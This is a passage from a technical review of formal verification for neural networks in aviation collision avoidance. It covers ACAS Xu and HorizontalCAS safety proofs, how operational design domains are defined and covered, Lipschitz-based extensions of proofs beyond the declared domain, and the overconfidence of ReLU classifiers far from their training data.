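Julian and Kochenderfer published the first such proof for a system resembling ACAS Xu. Parts of ACAS X were not publicly available, so they built a simplified version called HorizontalCAS, with 40 smaller networks. They fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and divided distances, directions and headings into 74.1 million cells. The verifier ReluVal used 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time to calculate which advisories each network could give in each cell. Another program then calculated,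 second by second, which cells an encounter could reach.

The program treats every advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so it finds every encounter that could happen and possibly some that could not. The system is safe under the assumed motion if none of these encounters ends in a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after losing vertical separation. HorizontalCAS kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

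In the analysis, the intruder flew perfectly straight and the aircraft turned at exactly the advised rate. A collision became reachable when turn rates were allowed to deviate slightly from these values. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained more cautious networks, which issued more alerts and remained safe with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. They had designed the system assuming that an intruder might turn at up to 1 degree per second, so the proof covers a narrower range of behaviour than the design.

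The original 45 networks were harder to analyse. In 2021, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues introduced closed-loop benchmarks based on them, which were challenging for the tools of the time. Bak and Tran said that existing closed-loop proofs for this system covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting positions. They set out to cover every starting position and speed in the box.

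The verification was feasible because the system was changed to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, and a program can run it on all the relevant ones. The analysis works backwards from collisions. For each group of collision states, it calculates where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and keeps the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to those states. It repeats this until no positions remain or it reaches one beyond the 60,760-foot limit, where encounters begin.

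Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and immediate, exact turns, all of which favoured the system. They also checked for collisions only once per second. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups, and the program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. To rule out rounding as the cause, they replayed such encounters with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided.

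In one of these encounters, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow drone. The system commands a turn at once, but the drone does not get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer detection range might fix this. In another, the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction passes from −π to π and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Both values mean straight behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

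None of this contradicts the Reluplex proofs, because none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart. The collisions are also rare. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when their vertical separation changed. The designers originally evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulations, which would probably have missed the second kind of collision.

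Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding is safe for every intruder speed, distance and angle in the box if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covers 18 per cent of the box, hundreds of times more than any Reluplex proof in the table above. It holds only if the aircraft's software includes the rounding step, because the original networks can give a different advisory at a point between the grid values. At 964 ft/s, just below this speed range, Bak and Tran found a collision when using the original networks.

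### The operating conditions of a reimplementation

These studies took their ranges from the data behind the networks or chose them for convenience. Werner and Christensen instead started from the planned operation of pyCASX, an open reimplementation inspired by ACAS X, and derived an ODD for each of its machine-learning parts. The complete system is meant for aeroplanes flying between 10,000 and 66,000 feet in controlled airspace, without adverse weather, and with a radio link that reports other aircraft's positions from at least 20 nautical miles away.

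The table compares the ODD of its horizontal part with the domains of the earlier work and converts knots to feet per second. It also includes the ODD from the MLEAP project, as Werner and Christensen quote it.

| Domain | Distance (ft) | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input box of the 45 networks | 0 to 60,760 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| HorizontalCAS proof | 0 to 50,000 | 200 | 185 |
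| Comparison with the table by Damour and colleagues | Grid of the table | 438 | 414 |
| Proof by Bak and Tran, with rounding | 0 to 60,760 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| MLEAP ODD | 499 to 185,318 | 50 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
| pyCASX ODD, horizontal part | 0 to 122,000 | 0 to 1,013 | 0 to 1,013 |

Both ODDs extend well beyond the distance limit of the verified networks. The pyCASX limit of 122,000 feet is about 20 nautical miles. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each would cover that distance in a minute, and the older limit of ten nautical miles in half a minute.

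The speed ranges also match poorly. The pyCASX ODD has a top speed of 1,013 ft/s, so the whole region of property 1 lies outside it, and the proof by Bak and Tran overlaps with it only between 1,000 and 1,013 ft/s. None of the older proofs would apply to pyCASX, because it has its own networks. Even if an operator flew the 2017 networks under the pyCASX conditions, almost none of the proved regions in this speed range would apply.

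Werner and Christensen criticise the MLEAP ODD for listing only six attributes, without units. Their own caption gives the speeds in feet per minute, but the unit is almost certainly feet per second, because a limit of 1,200 feet per minute is only 22 km/h.

### What the five inputs leave out

Even if a verifier had proved a suitable property of all 45 networks for every point in the input box, the inputs would still be measurements, and safety depends on the aircraft's true positions. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for measurement errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is 1,000 feet, or twice the separation that counts as a near mid-air collision. With these errors included, the calculation took about a hundred times as long, and they could no longer prove safety. In many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or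 a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out a series of reversals that ended in a collision. The pyCASX ODD sets the position error to zero.

It also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier research did. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each come a nautical mile closer in three seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer tested a three-second delay in a companion system, VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. With the delay, collisions became reachable because the system kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. They restored the guarantee by adding a rule against repeated reversals, without changing the networks.

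The inputs describe where the intruder is heading but not whether it is turning. An intruder flying straight and one starting a sharp turn can produce the same five inputs, and therefore the same advisory, although only one of them may be about to cross the drone's path. A proof about the networks cannot distinguish the two cases. A closed-loop proof can cover both, but only if it assumes some limit on the intruder's manoeuvres. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as fast and agile as the drone, since it could chase the drone into a collision.

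Each run of a network considers a single intruder, so the inputs also leave out any other aircraft. In pyCASX, a separate component combines the results and issues the strongest advisory if the advisories do not conflict. They could conflict when there is one intruder on each side, because the network could correctly advise a strong right turn for the first and a strong left turn for the second.

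## How is a declared domain shown to be complete and covered by the proofs?

The ACAS Xu studies left most of the input box unproved, and the box itself omitted conditions that matter in flight, such as a second intruder.

Let W be the set of inputs that a network will receive in operation, D the declared domain, and V the verified region, the part of D on which a verifier has proved the robustness property. The domain is complete if W lies inside D, and the proofs cover the domain if V equals D. If both conditions are met, the property holds for every operational input.

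A developer can achieve completeness without coverage, or coverage without completeness. A domain of one image is easy to cover but almost certainly incomplete, while the set of all possible images is complete but few useful properties hold on it. Shrinking the domain D usually raises coverage but may reduce completeness, so a coverage figure means little until the developer has justified D.

### Expert review and what it can miss

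EASA asks applicants to examine their ODD at two stages. Under objective DA-07, experts in the machine-learning component and in its integration into the wider system review whether the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. They also review conditions the applicant describes in words, such as weather or time of year.

Under Objective DM-08, once the applicant has results from the trained network, it should reassess the ODD, confirm that it identified the input space correctly, and check that the test data cover the whole ODD. By then the applicant has seen failures and unexpected data that it could not have reviewed at the start.

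*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a gap in an ODD that a first review can miss. A component used during take-off has an ODD with two parameters, altitude from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speed from Mach 0 to 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, the speed range should have gone up to about Mach 0.5. A proof over the whole specified range would not apply to a cargo aircraft at Mach 0.45.

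A missing parameter is harder to find than a wrong range. For example, the Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound, which rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the ODD leaves out temperature, the network can receive a Mach number that is in range but inappropriate for the conditions. Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to discover such omissions through testing, through ODD validation or from data gathered in service, by which time the aircraft has already flown with an incomplete ODD.

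Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that the description of an operating domain depends on human understanding of its variations and limits. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that completely defining the context could be intractable for a system in a complex, open world.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) assume that the description of the domain will be incomplete. The report, which is not FAA policy, applies Overarching Properties, an approach the FAA is considering for software that existing standards do not suit. One of the three properties, correctness, requires a product to do what its developers defined "under foreseeable operating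 conditions", which include all known normal and abnormal conditions. Paul and colleagues want customers, engineers and regulators to specify, audit and agree on these conditions together, at several levels of detail.

They still expect the conditions to be unbounded in most practical cases, so there may always be normal inputs that a network was not trained on and gets wrong. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras, each with its own network, to line up an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. A network cannot recognise its own error, so they require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check helps when the networks make different errors, but an unforeseen condition, such as an unusual runway surface, could cause the same error in all three.

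### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Developers can also start from recorded operations. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as an anchor point. Every anchor x_i has a bell-shaped function α_i, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these into one score:

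α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) (1 − α_2(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

If two anchors each contribute 0.5 at a point and the others contribute nothing, the score there is 0.75. A condition belongs to the derived ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developer first chooses what share of conditions like the recorded ones the ODD may wrongly exclude, then sets the threshold using recorded conditions that were held back.

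Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs they already knew, with a permitted exclusion of 10 per cent.

| System | Anchor points | Accepted samples that were in the known ODD | Samples in the known ODD that the method accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 622,110 | Over 99% | 59% |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | Over 99% | 46% |

The derived ODDs included very little outside the known ODD, but they missed about half of what was inside it because the recorded flights had not covered large parts of it. Half of the test samples were deliberately placed near anchor points, so the method would probably have accepted a smaller share of samples spread evenly over the ODD.

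A simpler way to derive a domain is to take the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the recorded points, but this tends to fill in holes in the domain. In one test, the team removed a region from the vertical system's ODD, and the hull still accepted 54.7 per cent of the points in that region. The anchor method accepted 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent when it also received examples of excluded points.

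Recorded data are most useful for checking whether the experts' ODD is complete. If recordings contain conditions outside that ODD, the experts either missed them or excluded them on purpose. The absence of such conditions is only weak evidence of completeness, since a rare storm may not appear in the recordings. Christensen and colleagues also caution that their method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. An unsafe condition that occurs often in the data will be inside the derived ODD.

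### The whole ODD and the limits of local proofs

The proofs or tests have to cover the whole domain that the developer declares. EASA asks applicants to verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD (objective LM-12) and to confirm that they have done so (LM-16). Stability here concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. Under LM-13, which concerns robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

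The objectives are consistent with this remark because EASA does not require a proof of stability. It expects verification cases that include nominal data, edge cases and corner cases. However, an applicant who wants to rely on proofs alone has to extend local results to the whole ODD.

Proofs can cover the whole domain when a network has few inputs. With two inputs, balls of radius 0.05 are squares of side 0.1, so 100 of them cover the unit square. The HorizontalCAS proof covered its domain in a similar way, with 74.1 million cells in three dimensions. EASA's 2024 remark is therefore too pessimistic for small networks that receive a few physical measurements.

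Images are different. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 grey values between 0 and 1. A common radius in robustness research is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, which lets each pixel vary over a range of 16/255. The ball then fills at most

(16/255)^784 ≈ 2 × 10^−943

of the cube of all possible images. A million balls that do not overlap fill at most 2 × 10^−937 of it, so for practical purposes the proved share is still zero.

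A defender of local proofs can reply that volume is the wrong measure of coverage. A box that includes 99 per cent of every pixel's range fills only 0.04 per cent of the cube, because 0.99^784 is about 0.0004. Nearly all of the cube is noise that no camera will record, and only the thin part that real images occupy needs to lie inside the verified region.

This reply is right about volume, but using it in a proof takes three further steps:

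1. Define the set M of real images in a form that a program can process. "Photographs of handwritten digits" is not such a definition.
2. Find a finite list of reference images and prove that the balls around them together contain all of M.
3. Prove the property on every ball.

Most published work on local robustness does only the third step, for a sample of test images. The second step can take a great deal of computation even if M is thin. Suppose real images differ in only ten independent ways, and covering each of them takes 16 steps. The developer then needs 16^10 balls, or about 1.1 trillion. At one second per proof, verifying them would take about 35,000 years.

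Coverage can also be measured by collecting new real images and counting the share that fall inside the existing balls. For handwritten digits, this share would be practically zero, as is the coverage by volume. Two people's 7s usually differ by almost the full range from black to white at some pixel near the edge of a stroke, but the ball allows a difference of only 8/255.

An image-formation model defines M, so the developer doesn't need as many balls. The developer can then divide up the operating conditions instead of the pixel values, but the result depends on how faithful the model is.

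### Dividing the conditions into cells

The hypothetical landing aid described earlier operates at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres, with the sun 5 to 60 degrees above the horizon. Steps of half a kilometre and 5 degrees divide this ODD into 8 × 11 = 88 cells. For each cell, a verifier tries to prove the property for every image that the model can produce under that cell's conditions. If it succeeds for 80 cells, coverage is 91 per cent, and the developer can investigate or exclude the conditions in the other eight.

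EASA suggests dividing data sets in the same way, with the applicant counting the data points in each cell. A count is much weaker evidence than a proof. A photograph taken at 3.2 kilometres with the sun at 37 degrees shows how the network responds to one image in that cell, but another photograph from the same cell may have a different background. EASA notes that codifying every background is impossible.

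The number of cells grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with ten intervals each give 10 billion cells, which would take 317 years at one second per cell. Covering pairs of attributes instead of all combinations reduces the work. This is a form of combinatorial testing, which *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* recommends as a quantitative measure of how thorough a data set is. In LM-16, EASA asks applicants to evaluate the trained model's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters.

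Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of intervals, so there are 4,500 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 100 tests are necessary, and 121 well-chosen tests are enough.

The saving has a price, which a small example with three yes/no conditions makes clear.

| Test | Low sun | Wet runway | Worn markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
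| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, the four tests include all four combinations of yes and no. But no test has low sun, a wet runway and worn markings together. If the network fails only when glare from low sun on a wet runway hides worn markings, full pair coverage will not reveal the failure.

Proofs over pairs do not have this weakness if they leave the other attributes free. A proof for low sun and a wet runway that allows any state of the markings includes the combination that the tests missed. With ten attributes, 100 such proofs for a single pair would cover the whole ODD. But each proof must hold over the full ranges of the other eight attributes, so a verifier is much more likely to return "unknown".

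### A method for removing unnecessary cells

Another approach is to remove cells that do not matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, published such a method in April 2026. It comes from DLR and has five steps:

1. Group related parameters, for example by merging the type and intensity of precipitation into one.
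2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependency follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Use the dependencies to exclude combinations that are impossible or not critical for safety.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into intervals, called bins, with smaller bins where it matters more for safety.
5. Check which combinations of bins contain at least one state from an executed test scenario.

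Coverage is the fraction of remaining combinations that contain such a state. The check passes only if coverage is 1. Otherwise, the method lists the missing combinations, and the developer turns them into new scenarios and repeats the check.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Its ODD had five parameters: the relative altitude of the intruder, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. They skipped the grouping step because there were so few parameters, and used bins of equal size.

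Two constraints reduced the number of cells. The first removes intruders that are too far above or below to cause a conflict in the time left. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near mid-air collision requires a vertical distance of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that matters is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

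At ten seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds on it is the full 1,500 feet of the ODD. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

| Stage | Cells | Cells containing recorded data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 | – | – |
| Previous advisory and intruder's vertical speed reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
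| After both constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The 1.97 million states from earlier simulations reached only 2,001 of the relevant cells, so the number of states alone would have made the coverage look more thorough than it was. Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The useful result is the list of 74,415 cells that the data did not reach.

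Most of the reduction came before the constraints were applied. The team used a single bin for the previous advisory, reasoning that it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter, so a test after any one of the nine possible advisories counts for all of them. But the previous advisory affects what the system advises, and Julian and Kochenderfer had traced possible collisions in VerticalCAS to repeated reversals of advice. The team also considered only intruders in level flight. If the intruder could climb or descend as fast as the aircraft using the system, the first constraint would stop excluding anything at about 13 seconds instead of 26.

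Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, meaning that it discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from how fast the aircraft can move, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart, because a bad advisory could bring them together again. Bak and Tran found such an encounter in ACAS Xu, where the system turned a drone back into the path of an intruder it was already clearing.

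Stefani and colleagues state that a covered cell has been tested, which doesn't mean the network behaves correctly in it. A developer could make the criterion much stronger by counting a cell only if a verifier has proved the property throughout it. For networks as small as these, the reduction might not be necessary, because the HorizontalCAS analysis processed more cells than the 55.3 million in the full VerticalCAS division. The reduction matters more for larger ODDs, but the team has not yet demonstrated it on one.

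### Checking data sets against an ODD

Where proofs do not reach, the argument rests on test data, and the proportions of the data then matter as well. In a companion paper from August, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the distribution of each parameter in a data set with the distribution that the ODD prescribes. They do this before checking combinations, because correcting the proportions means adding data, which changes the combinations too. (They call the check on combinations "completeness", but it concerns how much of a given ODD the data reach, which is coverage in the sense used here.)

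EASA mentions the standard chi-squared test as one way to compare distributions. The team found it unsuitable for very large data sets because even trivial differences become statistically significant. For example, if an ODD prescribes equal numbers of day and night scenarios, a set of 1.97 million scenarios, 50.2 per cent of them by day, would fail the test at the usual significance level.

They instead use two measures of the size of the difference. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. For a data set with 80 per cent day and 20 per cent night, it is

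0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

This is "moderate" on the team's proposed scale, and the developer should consider collecting more night scenarios. EASA sets no numerical thresholds, so the scale's limits are the team's own guidance.

A framework for self-driving vehicles compares data with both a system's ODD and the conditions the system will actually meet. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, developed it with the self-driving company Wayve and presented it to a United Nations working party on automated vehicles in 2025. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps. Assessors first check whether the training and test scenarios include all the relevant conditions, and then whether the scenarios occur in realistic proportions. Finally, developers can explain why their system is safe despite not meeting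 some of the requirements.

The university's example is a car that is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows. Assessors would look for snow in the data even though the ODD excludes it, because the car has to respond safely when snow starts to fall. A check against the ODD alone would pass a data set without snow. Comparing the ODD with conditions in London would also expose a gap in a formal argument, since a proof that the car drives correctly throughout its ODD does not cover its behavior in snow. The developer would need a separate property for those conditions, such as that the car slows down and stops safely.

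A check of data sets cannot determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough for the real world, although the university says the framework will do this. Even if a data set contains every relevant condition in the right proportions, the network may still handle some of them badly. The third step also requires somebody to judge whether a developer's explanation for missing snow scenarios is good enough.

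## What does a proof imply about inputs just outside the declared domain?

A proof of "for all x in D, P(f(x))" covers only members of D, so logically it gives no information about inputs outside D, however close they are. If D allows speeds up to 130 km/h, the proof is consistent with a network that works at 131 km/h and with one that fails there. The proof therefore gives no more information about small departures, such as a speed sensor that reads 1 per cent too high or a sun half a degree below the lowest permitted height, than about a large one, such as snow when the ODD excludes it.

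The two-input example network has the score s = 1.5 − h1 − 10 h2. The proof on the unit square did not depend on the coefficient 10, but the coefficient matters outside the square, where h2 becomes active as soon as x1 + x2 exceeds 2. Along the diagonal, the score reaches zero at (1.075, 1.075). Raising the coefficient to 1,000 would move this failure to (1.00075, 1.00075), and a larger coefficient would move it even closer to the square.

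The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so if D is closed and bounded and the score is positive on all of it, the score is also positive on some strip around D. But continuity alone doesn't determine how wide the strip is.

### A margin and a limit on the slope

Two further numbers give the strip a guaranteed width. One is the margin m, the lowest score anywhere in D. The other is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how much the score can change per unit of distance. The derivation is short:

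1. Take a point x outside D, at distance d from the nearest point y in D.
2. The score at y is at least m.
3. Between y and x, the score falls by at most L × d.
4. The score at x is therefore at least m − L × d, which is positive whenever d is less than m/L.

The path from y to x runs outside D, so L has to hold there too. In the example, the margin is 0.5. If distance means the largest change in either coordinate, the rate of change is the sum of the two slopes, ignoring their signs. Inside the square the slopes are at most 1 each, so L is 2. That value is too small once h2 is active, because the sum is then 20.

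| Calculation | Distance beyond the square | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 2, using the slope inside D | 0.25 | Wrong: the score at (1.25, 1.25) is −3.5 |
| 0.5 / 20, using the slope nearby | 0.025 | Sound, but cautious |
| Exact distance to the nearest failure | 0.075 | The property holds at every shorter distance |

The sound result is only a third of the true distance because it combines the lowest score, at the corner (1, 0), with the steepest slope, which occurs near (1, 1). Treating the corners separately and taking the smaller distance gives the exact answer, 0.075. Near (1, 1) the score starts at 1.5 and the slope is 20, which gives 1.5/20 = 0.075. Near (1, 0) the score starts at 0.5 and the slope is still 2, which gives 0.5/2 = 0.25.

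All three figures are for the worst direction. If x1 drops below 0 while x2 stays between 0 and 1, both neurons remain inactive and the score stays at 1.5 however far x1 falls. If a developer knows that a sensor can only drift downwards, the property may therefore hold much further outside the domain than m/L.

For classifiers, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a version of the rule that applies around a single input. With ordinary straight-line distance, the class cannot change within

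(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. If the two scores are 5 and 3 and L is 1, the guaranteed radius is about 1.41. Even a large margin gives a small guaranteed radius if L is large. On one photograph, an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a guaranteed radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

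Extending a property beyond D is also useful only where the network should still satisfy it. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is far away. If that guarantee extended to a nearby intruder on a collision course, it would prove the network faulty.

### Finding a constant that is small and correct

The usual way to bound L is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. In the example, a unit change in the inputs changes the value fed into either neuron by at most 2, and a unit change in both neurons changes the score by at most 1 + 10 = 11. The product is 22, but the true value is 20 because the two neurons cannot both rise at the full rate. Using 22 instead of 20 shrinks the guaranteed strip from 0.025 to about 0.023.

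In deep networks, this slack multiplies from layer to layer. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), such global bounds take little compute but are typically loose. Exact constants for a neighbourhood are available only for small networks, and estimates from sampled slopes are tighter but give no formal guarantee. A sampled estimate can repeat the error in the first row of the table if none of the samples falls where h2 is active.

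Another approach is to train the network so that an easily computed bound is good enough. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class that means "cannot certify". For a chosen distance ε, the network raises each rival class's score by the most that rival could gain on the winner within ε, and abstains if any rival then scores higher than the winner. Suppose the scores are 5 and 3, and each can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the rival can gain at most 2 per unit. For ε = 0.5 the rival rises to 4 and the network answers. For ε = 1.5 it rises to 6 and the network abstains. Training penalises unnecessary abstentions, which discourages scores that change sharply with the input.

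The bounds for these networks were several orders of magnitude smaller than for ordinary ones, and they were fairly tight. The steepest slopes that Leino and colleagues could find reached 83 per cent of the bound for handwritten digits, about 70 per cent for the 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and 47 per cent for a harder set of photographs. Since the constant holds over the whole input space, a developer can use it to extend a proof from any D, or to check each operational input as it arrives, whether or not it lies in D.

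The certified distances are still small in physical terms, too small to cover a foggy version of the same scene. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this type of network to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters classified 92.7 per cent of test photographs correctly. For 81.7 per cent, it was both correct and provably stable within a distance of 36/255, or 0.14. Brightening every value in a photograph by just one of 255 steps moves it by 0.22. At a distance of 0.42, roughly two such steps, the certified share fell to 55.8 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, the largest network reached 57.0 per cent accuracy, with 41.2 per cent certified at 0.14.

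An underestimate of L is dangerous because it makes the guaranteed distance too large. A layer's constant is commonly calculated with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, also found programming errors in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had released. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely affects the network's true constants. The certifier then calculated far smaller constants than the true ones, and reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust within a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images, Tobler and colleagues found an input within that distance that the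 network classified differently. They wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct, though some floating-point issues remain.

Some networks have no global constant. Brau and colleagues explain that attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows. The slope is still finite on a bounded strip around D, so the derivation above works with a constant for that strip. But that constant is difficult to calculate, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

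The derivation also assumes that nearby situations produce nearby inputs to the same network. ACAS Xu violates this assumption where the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, and where a change in the previous advisory makes the system switch to a different network. A constant for one network does not limit how much the output can change when the system switches to another.

### Searching for the edge of the property

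A developer can also look for the point where the property stops holding by enlarging D and rerunning the verifier. For the example network, an exact verifier would return "holds" for a strip of width 0.07 and a counterexample for 0.08. Repeatedly halving the interval between a success and a failure locates the edge to within a thousandth of the starting interval in ten runs. Plain interval arithmetic would prove the property only up to a width of about 0.023, the same as the layer-by-layer bound, unless it split the enlarged square.

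*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated runs by finding the nearest violation directly. It fixes a centre c and minimises the distance from c to an input x whose output, as computed by the network's equations, violates the property. A yes-or-no variable for each ReLU records whether it is active, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem exactly. If the nearest violation is at distance r, every input closer than r satisfies the property. For the example network and the centre (0.5, 0.5), r is 0.575, which is the square's radius of 0.5 plus the true extension of 0.075.

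One test used a small network that calculates power flows in an electricity grid from three inputs, with the centre at (125, 90, 100). When distance was measured as the largest change in any input, the exact radius was 16.24, compared with 4.52 from a Lipschitz bound. The exact cube therefore has about 46 times the volume of the cube from the Lipschitz bound.

The nearest violation in any direction limits the size of a ball around a fixed centre. Chehade and colleagues therefore offer two ways to find more of the region where the property holds. In the first, the program looks for violations on opposite sides of the centre, moves the centre to their average, and repeats until the ball touches the edge of the region in at least two places. In the second, it collects many balls, starting each new one outside those already found. The balls, which are cubes, get smaller towards the edge, and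 finitely many of them cannot exactly fill a region with slanting sides, so part of the region near the edge always remains unproved.

The exact calculation was slow for image classifiers with 894 neurons, so the team used a faster solver that took 1.3 seconds for a digit and 6 seconds for a colour photograph. Most of the balls for digits had a radius below 0.07. The faster solver finds the true minimum only under certain conditions. If it returns a violation that isn't the nearest, the ball is too large and contains the nearest one. The team's error figure of at most 0.004 comes from experiments, so a developer who needs a proof should verify the ball separately.

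Methods like these can answer the open-ended stability question in the ISO/IEC standard. But the region they find may extend far beyond D toward inputs that never occur in operation, while excluding a condition just outside the region that occurs every day.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concerns a boundary inside the verifier's search and keeps the set D fixed, so it is not another method of this kind, despite its title. The verifier splits a problem by fixing neurons as active or inactive, which produces a tree of smaller and smaller subproblems. The verdict boundary is the point on each branch where the subproblems become easy enough for a fast, approximate check. Jumping ahead to find this point, instead of checking every subproblem in turn, reduced the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent on 500 problems.

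The method helps indirectly with inputs outside D in two ways. First, faster runs reduce the time needed to verify an enlarged domain. Second, the approximate check calculates a lower bound on how far each subproblem is from violating the property. Once the verifier has proved every branch, the smallest of these bounds is a valid margin m for the whole of D, which the verdict "holds" does not include. This bound may be much smaller than the true margin, because the verifier stops refining a branch as soon as its bound is positive.

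### Confidence far from the data

Close to D, the property still holds if the margin is large enough and the slope is small enough. Further away, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many ReLU classifiers become highly confident, so low confidence can't be relied on as a warning.

The theorem shows that for almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100 per cent as x is multiplied by a growing number α. Confidence here is the standard softmax value, which is e raised to the power of the class's score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

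The proof works because a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, so each score then changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two scores have the same rate, the fastest-growing score's lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax gives its class a probability approaching 1.

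Suppose the score s in the example is the difference between the scores of two classes. The confidence in the first class is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and it changes along the diagonal as follows.

| Input | Distance from D | s | Favoured class and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | First, 82% |
| (1.075, 1.075) | 0.075 | 0 | Neither, 50% |
| (1.25, 1.25) | 0.25 | −3.5 | Second, 97% |
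| (2, 2) | 1 | −18.5 | Second, over 99.99999% |

The network's confidence is low only in a narrow band, and beyond that band its confidence in the wrong class is higher than its confidence in the right class anywhere inside D.

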